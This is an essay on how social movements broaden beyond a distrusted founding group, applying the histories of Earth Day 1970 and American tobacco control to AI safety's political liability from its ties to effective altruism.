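# How movements broaden beyond a stigmatized founding group: historical precedents and AI safety

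## AI safety's founding group and how founders become a liability

Social movements usually begin within one group, such as a church, a profession or a university circle. This founding constituency supplies the first volunteers, money and leaders. To change laws, most movements then need a wider base of people and organizations that will act, vote or give for them. This base is harder to build when the public or the political class distrusts the founders, or when the founders are too few and too alike to speak for anyone else. Environmentalists, tobacco-control advocates, opponents of abortion, nuclear freeze campaigners, population planners and climate activists all faced some version of this problem in the twentieth century.

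The term "AI safety" covers the people and organizations working to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI, and the policies they seek. Many of the field's early staff and much of its early money came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Since 2022, that connection has become a political liability.

### How a charity movement came to work on AI

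The root idea of EA comes from the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that anyone walking past a child drowning in a shallow pond would jump in, even if it meant losing a pair of shoes. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026), Singer retells the argument, saying that people in rich countries pass such ponds all the time because cheap goods like malaria bednets save lives. The thought experiment helped inspire a group at Oxford. In 2009 the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities (Nolan and Forlini, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, 2026). During the 2010s EA spread through universities, philanthropy and online communities, with malaria prevention and farm animal welfare among its main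 causes.

Longtermism, the view that protecting future generations should be a top priority, led EA from bednets to AI. If future people count as much as present ones, and there could be a great many of them, then even a small cut in the chance of human extinction outweighs most other good deeds. Advanced AI that people cannot control looked like one possible cause of extinction. Hardly anyone was working on it in the early 2010s, so by EA's reasoning an extra researcher or dollar would do an unusual amount of good. Eliezer Yudkowsky and a small circle around him were writing about the danger years before EA existed. EA added a steady supply of graduates looking for the most useful career, and donors willing to pay them.

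The largest of those donors was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. EA-linked groups have funded alignment research for years, and many effective altruists went to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Anthropic's early staff and funders had deep ties to the movement, although neither its CEO, Dario Amodei, nor its president, Daniela Amodei, has identified as an effective altruist.

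These recruits resembled one another. A 2024 survey of the movement, cited by Nolan and Forlini, found that its members were 68.8% male, 75% white and 70% left-leaning, with an average age of 32.4. This profile makes the group easy to caricature, though there is nothing disgraceful about it. It also means that few members had natural credibility with conservatives, trade unionists or churchgoers.

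### What damaged EA's name

Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and EA's most famous supporter, was the first to damage the movement's reputation. FTX's charitable fund had been giving to AI safety among other causes. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a year later a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The fraud had nothing to do with AI, but he had said publicly that he wanted to get rich in order to give the money away on EA's principles.

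In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI fired the company's CEO, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Two of the four directors who removed him had ties to EA. The board had not cited the danger of AI, but many people in the technology industry thought the episode showed what EA would do with power over a company.

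EA became a target of the US government only in September 2026, after Altman, Dario Amodei and other industry figures called for slower AI development because of catastrophic risks. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, an under secretary there, said on Fox News that a "pretty dystopian" ideology lay behind both EA and the campaign for AI safety, and the Trump adviser David Sacks placed EA-linked organizations in what he calls the "Doomer Industrial Complex", as Scribner reports. The president called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described an organized effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy, and Singer quotes an internal White House memo that accused the movement of "putting shrimp over families", presumably a jab at its work on animal welfare. A week later,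 *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that Trump's allies were presenting Amodei as the face of AI "doomerism".

Hostility to EA also comes from the left. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, published in the left-leaning *New Republic*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified hoarding wealth. In November, the socialist magazine *Jacobin* published *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), which argued that EA money ends up with other effective altruists. Critics also still find new material in FTX four years after its collapse. The *Jacobin* article pointed out that Manifund, an EA fundraising body, had recently hired Caroline Ellison, who ran FTX's sister trading firm and has a fraud conviction.

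### Damage with the public and damage with political elites

Despite all this, polling suggests that the movement does not have a bad reputation with the average voter, who until recently had never heard of it.

The best evidence comes from Rethink Priorities, a research organization with its own roots in EA, which surveyed about 5,600 US adults between February and April 2025 and weighted the results to match the population. Respondents first picked the terms they had heard of from a list. An estimated 12% of adults would pick "effective altruism", but 8% would pick "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a phrase the researchers had made up. People seem to pick terms because they recognize the separate words. So the researchers asked everyone who picked EA whether they had at least a basic understanding of it, and asked those who said yes to explain it briefly in writing. If vague allusions to EA's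 core ideas are accepted, 1 to 2% of adults had really heard of it. The estimate falls to about 1% if the answer had to refer clearly to one of those ideas or to a person or scandal tied to the movement. The researchers did not count copied definitions.

The collapse of FTX did little to raise public awareness of effective altruism (EA). Rethink Priorities' *How many people have heard of effective altruism* reports a survey of 6,130 people in April 2022, seven months before the collapse. About 19% claimed to know the term, and 2.6% passed the strictest checks of whether they did. Later polls found no surge in awareness after the scandal. In 2025, far more people had heard of FTX (16%) or Bankman-Fried (20%) than of EA, which suggests that most of the public associated the scandal with cryptocurrency.

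Among the few who did know EA, 65 to 70% felt positive about it and 20 to 28% negative. Those who had also heard of FTX gave EA lower ratings, 4.4 against 5.6 on the strict count. That gap is consistent with the scandal having done harm, but people who follow financial news may also differ from others in ways that affect their view of EA. The sample is also small, since one or two percent of 5,600 is about 55 to 110 people. In the previous wave, *Pulse 2024*, only 51% of those who knew EA on the strict count felt positive and 38% negative, but the researchers do not treat the difference between the waves as a reliable change.

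Among respondents who had not heard of EA, 57% liked the idea and 7% disliked it after reading a short neutral description. Democrats were more positive than Republicans (67% against 50%), and opinion had become slightly less favorable since 2024, especially among Republicans, older people and those with less education. Even so, EA did not have a widespread bad reputation at that point.

These figures all predate September 2026. Senior officials have since used the term in front of millions of people who had no opinion about it, so awareness is probably higher now, but it is unclear whether opinion has soured. The attacks do not seem to have reassured people about AI itself. Nolan and Forlini cite a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans said that AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

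The damage is much clearer among political elites, meaning officials, their staff, and the journalists and commentators around them. They know what EA is and who funds whom, and can decline a meeting because of it. They have been hostile in public, but no one has measured how many votes or meetings AI safety has lost as a result. Nolan and Forlini read the campaign as a way to discredit the wider anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation, which would make EA a convenient means of attack more than the real target. Singer, who is not a neutral party, replies that the critics don't understand the movement and that its warnings about AI have proved right. He may be right, but accurate warnings about AI do little to help an organization whose problem is its association with EA.

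### How stigma spreads through ties

Stigma by association occurs when people or ideas lose standing because of their ties to a discredited group. Amodei is a fair example, since Trump's allies attacked him as the face of the outlook they attribute to EA, though he has never claimed the EA label.

Observers first sort people into groups and attach a stereotype to each group, a pattern that social psychologists have studied closely and that Link and Phelan's *Conceptualizing Stigma* (2001) takes as a starting point. Then an observer notices someone's tie to a group, such as a past job, a grant or a shared office, and, knowing little else about the person, suspects that they share the group's faults. Finally, the observer acts on the suspicion by withholding a job, an invitation or a vote. Even a cautious employer or senator who doesn't believe the stereotype may drop someone because others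 might believe it, and because being seen with that person would tie the employer or senator to the group too.

Pacific Standard's *Are Ties to a Notorious Institution a Career Killer?* describes research in which people thought worse of a wrongdoer's colleagues, and were less likely to hire them, when the wrongdoer ranked high in the organization. It made no difference whether the wrongdoer had lied for personal gain or for the company. One of the researchers suggested that an organization might limit the damage to colleagues' reputations by playing down the wrongdoer's status and treating the misdeeds as personal flaws. EA could not easily do that with Bankman-Fried, because it had held him up as a model.

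In the early 1950s, Hollywood employers shut out some 300 actors, writers and others whom they suspected of being communists. Elizabeth Pontikes, Giacomo Negro and Hayagreeva Rao measured whether having worked with someone on the blacklist hurt the careers of artists who were never on it. Stanford GSB (2010), the business school where Rao teaches, reports that an artist's chances of finding work fell by 13% after a former co-worker was blacklisted, even if the two had worked together before any list existed. For actors who had worked with a writer later named, the drop was 20%. The drop was larger for artists with a top-ten box-office film behind them (16%) than for similar artists in less successful films (10%). An Oscar helped somewhat, limiting the drop to 9%.

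The study is persuasive because these people had worked with suspected communists before the blacklist existed, so the penalty cannot have been a punishment for open solidarity. They may still have shared those co-workers' politics more often than others did, and employers may have been reacting to that. I also would not assume the 13% applies to think tanks in Washington. But the study shows that people can lose work over an old, innocent and purely professional tie.

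*Destigmatization and Its Imbalanced Effects in Labor Markets*, a later study of the same archives, found that as the stigma of the blacklist faded, former co-workers of listed artists came to suffer a larger employment penalty than the listed artists themselves. The proposed explanation is that employers consciously corrected for their prejudice against listed artists, but didn't notice, and so didn't correct for, a vaguer unease about the artists' associates. An experiment on physical disability produced the same imbalance. If the pattern holds for movements, organizations that merely took EA money could remain stigmatized for longer than EA does.

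### Four ways to reach people who are not already members

A movement in this position can change who speaks for it, who belongs to it, who makes its decisions or what it says. Sociologists often describe the last of these changes in terms of frames. *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) adopts Erving Goffman's definition of a frame as a scheme of interpretation that lets people recognize and label what is going on around them. A movement's frame identifies a problem and who is to blame, proposes a remedy and gives people a reason to act. Reframing means restating the problem so that a different audience sees it as their own.

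*Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation* (Snow, Rochford and colleagues, 1986) distinguishes four ways a movement's frame and a recruit's outlook come to fit together. It draws on fieldwork among two religious movements, the peace movement and several neighborhood groups. An imaginary campaign against a town's waste incinerator can illustrate all four.

- Frame bridging connects the movement to people who already agree but have no link to it. The campaign writes to a local asthma group that dislikes the smoke and has never heard of the campaign.
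- Frame amplification takes a value the audience already holds and makes it vivid. The campaign tells homeowners that a family's right to clean air in its own garden is at stake.
- Frame extension adds concerns that were incidental to the movement but matter to the people it wants. The campaign starts demanding new jobs for the incinerator's workers, and the union joins.
- Frame transformation replaces the audience's old understanding with a new one. Residents who had put up with the smoke as a fact of life come to see it as an injustice that somebody chose.

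The methods further down the list require more of the movement. Bridging takes little effort, but it reaches only people who are already persuaded. Extension brings in newcomers, who can then expect the movement to spend time on their concerns. Mission drift, a gradual change in what the movement works for, tends to start at this point.

Opponents often try to rebut or undermine a movement's frame, which Benford and Snow call counterframing. They give the example of the Chinese student protesters of 1989, who correctly expected the state to call them counterrevolutionary. To keep the label from fitting, the students made only reformist demands and drew on traditional stories of devotion to the community. "Americanism, not effective altruism" is a counterframe of the same type. It turns a dispute about the risks of a technology into one about loyalty, so explaining the risks better does not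 answer it.

### How well the historical cases fit

The founders in the six historical cases were not all unpopular for the same reason, and the reason affects which remedies make sense.

Population control is the only one of these movements that was damaged by what its supporters did. Eugenicists were among its early backers, and some governments pursuing its targets coerced people into sterilization. In three other movements, the founders' religion or ideology was the liability. The American anti-abortion movement grew up largely within the Catholic Church, at a time when many Protestants regarded abortion as a Catholic concern. Religious and temperance reformers led the early campaigns against cigarettes, and the nuclear freeze came out of a peace movement that its opponents called soft on the Soviet Union. In environmentalism and climate activism, the main problem was that the founders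 came from a narrow range of people. Environmentalism began with well-off, mostly white conservationists, and climate activism began with scientists and environmental organizations.

AI safety has each of these problems to some degree, but population control, the precedent with the worst scandal, fits it least well. The abuses in population control were committed to advance the cause, so reformers had to change the cause itself. Bankman-Fried's fraud took place in an unrelated business, and no change to AI policy would make up for it. The cases of ideological distrust and social narrowness seem closer, though they differ from AI safety too. American voters in 1970 knew what the Catholic Church was, whereas hardly any in 2025 could say what EA was. None of the six movements had so many of its early members employed by the industry it wanted to restrain.

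Cases like these are also hard to learn from because people remember them for what they achieved. Suppose a hundred movements recruit doctors as spokespeople and ten of them win. If historians write only about those ten, recruiting doctors will look like a reason they won, even though ninety other movements did the same and lost. Framing research has a related weakness. Benford (1997), a coauthor of the 1986 paper, was still calling for systematic empirical studies more than a decade after that paper appeared. The six cases do include movements that broadened and lost their independence, their original goal or half the electorate, but none that tried to broaden and attracted no new supporters. There must have been many of those, and we would learn more about AI safety's odds from a record of them than from another success.

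## Letting newcomers define the issue: Earth Day 1970

On April 22, 1970, about 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day, a day of teaching, marches and clean-ups devoted to pollution and the natural world. Conservation groups had campaigned for nature for decades, but they did not run the event. Many of the organizers were new to the cause and chose their own topics. This was a case of frame extension, in which a movement takes on new concerns to attract recruits, except that here the recruits added the concerns themselves.

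### What the older groups worked on

Wealthy hunters and bird lovers started some of the first American conservation groups. Theodore Roosevelt and fellow sportsmen formed the Boone and Crockett Club in 1887. The Policy Circle's *Earth Day and the Rise of America's Conservation Movement* recounts that two Boston women, Harriet Hemenway and Minna Hall, organized one of the first state Audubon societies. A national society followed in 1905 to stop hunters from shooting birds for their plumes.

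The movement was still small and divided in 1950, according to historian Adam Rome's *The Prehistory of Earth Day* (2013). Its biggest groups were made up of hunters and anglers. Audubon had 17,000 members, nearly all in the East. The Sierra Club had 7,000, mostly in California, and applicants needed two members to vouch for them. These groups worked on wildlife, parks and wilderness. None fought air pollution, and the only one with a strong record on water pollution, the Izaak Walton League, had shrunk from 175,000 members in the 1920s to 40,000.

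City residents who wanted cleaner air formed their own groups, such as Stamp Out Smog in Los Angeles, and a few trade unions dealt with toxic chemicals in the workplace. Hardly anyone thought of these issues and wildlife conservation as one subject. Denis Hayes, who coordinated Earth Day, recalled in the Harvard Gazette's *How Earth Day gave birth to environmental movement* (2020) that the president of Audubon had asked him, "What the hell does clean air have to do with birds?"

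### Five groups with different reasons to care

Rome traces the new movement to five groups that had grown worried about the environment separately during the 1950s and 1960s.

Liberal Democrats came to environmental issues through economics. After the party lost the 1956 presidential election, the historian Arthur Schlesinger and the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that government had to provide clean air and an unspoiled countryside because Americans could not buy them, even as they could buy more and more goods. President Lyndon Johnson took up the argument and signed almost 300 conservation and beautification measures.

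Many scientists had thought political campaigning was beneath them or would threaten their objectivity. Nuclear tests changed some minds. In 1958 the biologist Barry Commoner and a group of St. Louis women formed a committee on radioactive fallout, which asked parents to mail in their children's baby teeth for testing. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, a 1962 bestseller about pesticides, persuaded many more biologists that they had a duty to speak up.

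Middle-class women did much of the local work, often presenting it as an extension of caring for a home and children. Hazel Henderson founded Citizens for Clean Air in New York by handing leaflets to other mothers while walking her baby in the park. The group soon had more than 20,000 members, about three-quarters of them women. The women active across the country were overwhelmingly white and mostly well educated, and critics later faulted the whole movement for staying that way.

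Young critics of American institutions disagreed about the environment. Hippies saw nature as a refuge from consumer society. Some student radicals blamed capitalism for pollution, while other radicals dismissed the environment as a distraction from social justice.

Some conservation groups had already begun to change. In 1961 the National Wildlife Federation, which until then had represented local hunting and fishing clubs in Washington, opened its membership to people who neither hunted nor fished. Audubon took longer. The pesticide DDT was killing birds, but the society's board feared a fight with the chemical industry and didn't oppose its use until 1967.

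A Galbraith liberal and a commune dweller could hardly have written a joint manifesto. Earth Day did not require one.

### How Nelson gave up control of the event

Gaylord Nelson, a Democratic senator from Wisconsin, had spent years trying to interest Congress in the environment. In August 1969 he read a magazine article about teach-ins, the campus events at which students and professors debated the Vietnam War. The next month, in Seattle, he called for a national teach-in on the environment. *The Spirit of the First Earth Day* (Lewis, 1990) quotes him as wanting to "force the issue" into the country's political dialogue.

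Fred Dutton, a veteran Democratic operative, drew up a plan to run the teach-in like an election campaign. According to *A Grassroots Movement*, a history from the Wisconsin Historical Society and the University of Wisconsin's Nelson Institute, the plan included position papers, a standard curriculum, vetted student volunteers and an official song. Nelson accepted much of Dutton's advice on fundraising and office work but refused to direct the event from Washington. He told Americans to mark the day "in any way they want", and he recruited a Republican congressman as co-chair so that the event would not look like a Democratic project.

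A separate nonprofit handled inquiries, with a handful of young staff under Hayes, who was 25. *A Grassroots Movement* puts its budget at $124,000, and Lewis puts it at about $190,000. Early donors included the Conservation Foundation ($25,000) and two labor organizations, the United Auto Workers and the AFL-CIO ($2,000 each). Hayes remembers the auto workers as by far the biggest supporter because they later printed the newsletters and paid the postage. The union was not an obvious ally, since car exhaust was a main cause of smog.

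The staff then changed the name. Hayes sent organizers to campuses in January 1970, and they reported that students weren't interested. Most of the letters to Nelson's office came from college-educated mothers aged 25 to 35. "Teach-in" sounded too academic for them, so the advertising writer Julian Koenig suggested "Earth Day", which the staff first used in a full-page *New York Times* advertisement on January 18. Hayes gave this account of the campus visits fifty years later and may have exaggerated student indifference. The Associated Press had reported in November 1969 that young people had found "a new supercause", and thousands of students filled a field house in Michigan for an environmental rally that February. Perhaps only the committed antiwar activists were uninterested.

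Local organizers made the remaining decisions. In an essay for *Process History*, Rome writes that groups formed solely for the occasion ran most of the events. They had to decide what counted as an environmental issue, whether to link up with other movements and whose money to refuse. Cleveland held a Crisis in the Environment Week, and Birmingham, Alabama, included the day in its Right to Live Week. Rome counts about 1,500 colleges and 10,000 schools that took part, although the press at the time reported 2,000 colleges. Nelson's original idea did not include schools, which joined partly because an employee of the National Education Association promoted the day in its state journals. When money ran short in February, Nelson considered closing the Washington office because the events would clearly go ahead without it.

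Albion, a small city in Michigan, is one example of what people did with this freedom. *Every Day is Earth Day* (Hungerman and Moorthy, 2021) describes how Walt Pomeroy, a geology student at Albion College, led residents in cleaning up a stretch of the Kalamazoo River. Students then gathered to smash cans, sold the aluminum ones for scrap, and sent the others back to the manufacturers to suggest that they switch to reusable containers. The city turned the riverbank into a park, which is still open, and set up a recycling center. Pomeroy founded a confederation that came to represent more than 100 student groups, and he later became a regional vice president of Audubon, the bird conservation society.

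Other local committees kept working after Earth Day. Some campaigned for new laws, and others, especially in university towns, opened ecology centers that funded themselves by recycling. The national staff went into electoral politics.

### Members, polls and an election

Membership of the older groups rose sharply but unevenly, according to figures that UC Santa Barbara's *Lecture Notes on Environmental Issues* reproduces from a 1993 history by Kirkpatrick Sale.

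| Group | Earlier figure | 1970 | 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Wildlife Federation | 271,000 (1966) | 540,000 | 818,000 |
| Sierra Club | 20,000 (1959) | 113,000 | 165,000 |
| Audubon | 41,000 (1962) | 81,500 | 400,000 |
| Wilderness Society | 27,000 (1962) | 54,000 | 50,000 |
| Izaak Walton League | 52,000 (1966) | 53,600 | 52,000 |

Rome puts Audubon above 100,000 in 1970, so the numbers are approximate, but they show that much of the growth came before Earth Day. McCloskey's (2005) memoir of running the Sierra Club, *Taking Over as Environmentalism Takes Off*, reports 79,000 members in February 1969 and 131,000 at the end of 1971. He credits much of that growth to the press coverage leading up to Earth Day, which made people look for an environmental group to join, and the Sierra Club was one they had heard of.

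Public concern about pollution also grew. In 1965 George Gallup asked Americans which three of ten national problems the government should give most attention, and 17% picked air and water pollution. In late April 1970, 53% picked it, making it second only to crime, according to Resources for the Future's *Environment an Enduring Concern*. Earth Day cannot explain the whole rise, because a huge oil spill off Santa Barbara and a fire on Cleveland's polluted Cuyahoga River also happened between the two polls. The second poll also came just after the heaviest publicity, and pollution soon dropped off the list of problems that people named unprompted. Support for action held up better. In 1977, 47% of Americans thought the government was spending too little on the environment, and 11% thought it was spending too much.

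In the fall of 1970 the Earth Day staff named twelve members of the House the "Dirty Dozen" and campaigned to defeat them, on a budget that Hayes remembers as about $50,000. Seven lost, including both Democrats on the list and five of the ten Republicans, according to HuffPost's *Earth Day 2017* (2017). The most powerful of the seven was George Fallon of Baltimore, chairman of the House Public Works Committee. Hayes believes that environmental voters supplied more than the margin of victory. But Legal Planet's *The Dirty Dozen Rides Again* (2019) quotes him as saying that the staff picked targets partly because they were in tight races, so some of the seven would probably have lost anyway.

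### How much Earth Day caused

Congress passed much of the country's basic environmental law in these years. The National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study the effects of their projects, took effect in January 1970. The Clean Air Act followed in December 1970, the same month the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opened. The Clean Water Act came in 1972 and the Endangered Species Act in 1973. Earth Day cannot have caused all of these laws, because President Nixon signed the first almost four months before it took place on April 22. In February, he also sent Congress a special message on the environment, and the House voted 228 to 150 against a bill to increase logging in the national forests.

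Hayes argues that fear of the Dirty Dozen campaign explains the lopsided votes for the Clean Air Act. The Congressional Record (1970) shows that the Senate passed its version 73 to 0 on September 22, six weeks before the November election. The House had already approved the bill 374 to 1, according to Natural Resources Council of Maine's *Climate Action Needs Bipartisan Spirit Clean Air Act*. The election may have helped the bill through its final negotiations and helped later laws, but it came too late to explain those votes.

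Activists played a small part in writing the Clean Air Act, according to its most detailed history, *The Making of the Clean Air Act* (Daniels, Follett and Davis, 2020). It found that people who were decidedly not environmentalists worked out many of the key provisions behind closed doors, and that the idea of national standards came from the Nixon administration. Nixon expected to face Senator Edmund Muskie, the bill's sponsor, in the 1972 election. Each tried to propose a stricter law than the other, and other scholars cited in the history think the act ended up stricter than either man wanted.

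That rivalry only made sense if voters cared about clean air, which is probably why Earth Day mattered. Time (1970) said the Senate vote reflected public anger. Hayes also says Nixon's aide John Ehrlichman told him that the president watched the Earth Day crowds on television, saw a Republican rival addressing the largest of them, and decided on the spot to create the EPA. The story is secondhand and both men had reason to like it, but it fits what historians say about Nixon's motives.

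Pressure had been building long before Earth Day. *American Environmentalism*, a study of activism from 1820 to 1995, starts the modern period around 1960, with Carson, rather than in 1970. Some environmental law would have passed without Earth Day. The event probably made it stronger, but nobody can measure by how much.

The local effects are easier to test, because it rained in some places and not in others. Hungerman and Moorthy reasoned that bad weather would have spoiled Earth Day events in some communities for reasons unrelated to local politics. They compared rainfall on April 22, 1970, with answers to a national survey between 1977 and 1993. Among people who were under 20 at the time, those who had rain on Earth Day later supported environmental spending less than those who had dry weather. Each extra millimeter of rain had about the same effect as being a year older. Rain on other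 days that April generally made no difference, which is good evidence that the events themselves mattered.

There is little direct data on how much rain reduced attendance, and the study's comparison of wet and dry places misses anything that affected the whole country, such as television coverage. Hungerman and Moorthy also linked rain on Earth Day to more carbon monoxide and more birth defects one or two decades later, but those results deserve more caution because they depend on a much longer chain of causes. Even so, very few protests have left evidence this good of a lasting effect on the people who were there.

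### What the conservationists gave up

The older groups lost control over what their cause was about. McCloskey writes that the Sierra Club had worked only on conserving nature, and that almost overnight its agenda "grew a hundredfold" to include pollution, public health, population growth, energy, transportation and nearly anything else related to the environment. Staff had to learn new subjects and find new experts. The club was not yet working on clean air when Congress passed the Clean Air Act, the new movement's biggest victory.

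Newcomers also brought aims that the founders did not share. In Madison, Wisconsin, a young activist won a seat on the board of the local Sierra Club chapter on a petition demanding an immediate end to the war in Asia and a norm of no more than two children per family. Many people at the new ecology centers had no interest in legislation and wanted to persuade individuals to consume less, which McCloskey thought far too weak a response to powerful polluters. Some students found the established leaders timid, and at the Michigan rally they booed Walter Reuther, the head of the union that was paying for Earth Day's postage.

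McCloskey thought the trade-off was worthwhile, and he points to the Izaak Walton League, which never embraced the new issues "and thus never grew". The membership figures support him only in part. The Sierra Club's membership quadrupled between 1959 and early 1969, while the club still worked mainly on parks and wilderness. Rome attributes that growth largely to its combative director, David Brower, who attacked dam builders in full-page newspaper advertisements. The board didn't make "environmental survival" a priority until the fall of 1969. The Wilderness Society, which focused narrowly on wilderness, also doubled its membership in the 1960s. Breadth seems to have mattered more in the 1970s, when Audubon grew almost fivefold and the Wilderness Society shrank slightly.

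The conservation groups had not planned Earth Day. Nelson led none of them, so he had no members who could object when he invited everyone else to define the issue. The groups could only decide afterwards whether to follow, and the Sierra Club followed more eagerly than most.

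## Changing who speaks with authority: tobacco control from moral reform to medicine

Earth Day widened a movement by letting newcomers decide what it was about. The American campaign against smoking kept the same target for a century but changed its messengers, the people who make a movement's case. Temperance reformers led the first campaign and had lost nearly all their bans by 1927. Doctors and statisticians took up the issue around 1950, mostly for reasons unrelated to the earlier campaign, and nonsmokers and parents joined after them.

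### The Anti-Cigarette League

Organized opposition to cigarettes grew out of the fight against alcohol. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union set up a Department for Overthrow of Tobacco Habit in 1883. Partly because of its lobbying, 23 states had outlawed tobacco sales to minors by 1890, according to the U.S. Surgeon General's *A Historical Review of Efforts to Reduce Smoking in the United States*.

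In Chicago in 1899, Lucy Page Gaston, a temperance activist and former schoolteacher, founded what became the Anti-Cigarette League of America. Within two years she claimed it had 300,000 members, according to a profile in Chicago magazine. Gaston had children sign a pledge not to smoke and sent boys into shops to catch merchants who sold to minors. She also persuaded employers, including the retailer Montgomery Ward, to forbid their workers to smoke cigarettes even outside working hours.

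About fifteen states also banned cigarette sales to adults, starting with North Dakota in 1895. These victories were weaker than they looked. *Social Reformers and Regulation* (Alston, Dupre and Nonnenmacher, 2000) found that reformers won where few people smoked or where no local jobs depended on cigarettes. Only 2% of Americans smoked cigarettes in 1900, according to Cassandra Tate's history of the campaign, cited in *Nothing New Under the Sun* (Boyd, 2001). Merchants got around the bans by selling overpriced matches with free cigarettes. In Gaston's own state, Illinois, a judge struck down the 1907 ban two days before it was due to start, because its title described it only as a law to "regulate" cigarettes.

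Indiana repealed its ban in 1909, and Kansas gave up the last one in 1927. By 1930, 40% of Americans smoked.

### Why the moral case failed

Gaston's allies were right that cigarettes were dangerous. They predicted emphysema, heart disease and harm to pregnant women without scientific evidence, and mixed these warnings with nonsense. One League pamphlet described a leech that dropped dead after sucking a smoker's blood. Another quoted Thomas Edison's belief that cigarettes often made boys insane. Gaston recommended a fruit diet to cure the habit, and in 1914 she attended a eugenics conference at which one speaker blamed cigarettes for "pulling down the race". Nobody could yet tell which predictions were right, so people had little basis for judging them except their opinion of the person making them.

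Anti-cigarette campaigners usually told smokers they were wicked. They called them "cigarette fiends" and treated smoking as a character flaw that led to drink and crime. This did the campaigners little harm while hardly anyone smoked, but as cigarettes spread, it insulted more and more of the voters and legislators they needed. When Gaston addressed the Chicago City Council in 1917, one alderman remarked that the mayor and about half the aldermen smoked. The League's board fired her in 1921, and its chairman complained that she did not even want the directors to smoke. After Kansas repealed its ban, a Topeka newspaper ran a cartoon that, as the Kansas Historical Society describes it, showed the state arm in arm with an attractive "Lady Nicotine" while a crotchety old reformer hissed at her.

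Enforcement provoked more opposition to cigarette bans. Utah banned cigarettes in 1921 but did little to enforce the ban until early 1923, when police arrested several well-known citizens for smoking in public dining rooms. *The Cigarette Ban of the 1920s Caused an Uproar* (Reeve 1995) describes the crowd that packed a Salt Lake City theater to condemn the "freak" law. The legislature repealed it that year.

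A more tactful leader might also have lost, because of the First World War. The army put cigarettes in the daily ration, and the YMCA and the Salvation Army, which had campaigned against smoking, handed them out to soldiers. Gaston opposed sending cigarettes to the troops, which made her look unpatriotic as well as prudish. Tate thinks the war did more to promote cigarettes than anything else, including advertising. In the 1920s the argument moved from morality to personal liberty, which favored the smokers.

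One part of the campaign lasted. By 1940 every state except Texas had a law against selling cigarettes to minors.

### The 1950 studies

Deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Richard Doll, a physician, and Austin Bradford Hill, a statistician, set out to learn why. Thun recalls in *When truth is unwelcome* that both men smoked and expected the cause to be road tar and car exhaust.

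*Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (Doll and Hill, 1950) is a case-control study, which compares the pasts of people who have a disease with those of similar people who do not. Interviewers questioned 709 lung cancer patients in London hospitals and, for each one, a patient without cancer of the same sex and about the same age, usually in the same hospital. Of the 649 men with lung cancer, only 2 had never been smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 men without cancer. The odds of having smoked were therefore 647 to 2 among the men with lung cancer and 622 to 27 among the others. The first odds are about 14 times the second, which is roughly how many times more likely a smoker was to get lung cancer than a non-smoker. Among the smokers, 26% of those with lung cancer had recently smoked the equivalent of 25 or more cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5% of those without cancer.

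The interviewers might have pressed cancer patients harder about smoking. Doll and Hill could check for this because the interviewers had wrongly believed that 209 patients had lung cancer. Those patients reported smoking about as much as the others without the disease. Doll and Hill concluded that smoking was "an important factor" in causing lung cancer.

The American study included a larger share of nonsmokers, but the contrast between lung cancer patients and other patients was just as clear. Ernst Wynder, a medical student with no training in statistics, and Evarts Graham, a famous chest surgeon, studied 605 men with lung cancer. Only 1.3% were nonsmokers, against an estimated 14.6% of comparable hospital patients, and 51.2% smoked more than 20 cigarettes a day, against 19.1%.

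Graham was a heavy smoker who had doubted that the study was worth doing, but his name helped its reception. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* had hesitated over a smaller study with a similar design, and it published both papers once Graham's arrived. Three smokers who had started out skeptical were also much harder to dismiss than Gaston, whom critics could call a scold who had disapproved of cigarettes before she knew anything about them.

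Gaston had not recruited the new messengers, however. Temperance groups did not commission the 1950 studies, and the researchers were credible largely because they were independent. Tobacco in History and Culture's *Antismoking Movement From 1950* (2016) does trace a direct link between the two campaigns through the temperance movement, and some people disliked tobacco throughout the intervening years.

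### A committee that neither side could call biased

Larger studies, which followed healthy people for years to see who fell ill, soon confirmed the result. In 1957 the surgeon general, who heads the US Public Health Service, called heavy smoking a cause of lung cancer, and in 1962 Britain's Royal College of Physicians said much the same about smoking. The tobacco industry kept answering that the matter needed more research.

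In 1961 four health associations, including the American Cancer Society, asked President Kennedy for a commission on smoking. The next year Surgeon General Luther Terry invited medical groups, federal agencies and the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby, to help set one up. According to the committee's own account, *Introduction, Summaries, and Conclusions*, these organizations listed more than 150 scientists and doctors, and each organization could veto any name without giving a reason. They took particular care to remove anyone who had taken a public position on smoking. Terry chose ten members from the remaining names, five of whom smoked, according to PBS's *This surgeon general's famous report alerted Americans to the deadly dangers*. Their task was only to judge whether smoking was harmful. Recommendations would come later, from a different process, so the industry could accept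 the panel without agreeing to any policy.

This neutrality had drawbacks. Donald Shopland, who worked on the committee's staff, told the Cancer History Project that the rules excluded almost everyone who had done research on the subject. The members had some 7,000 studies to read and spent their first two meetings working out how to begin. The surgeon assigned to write the cancer chapter gave too much weight to heredity, in Shopland's view, and an epidemiologist on the committee took 30 days off from his job to rework it. The committee also declined to call smoking an addiction, relying on the World Health Organization's definition at the time. No surgeon general issued a report on nicotine addiction until 1988.

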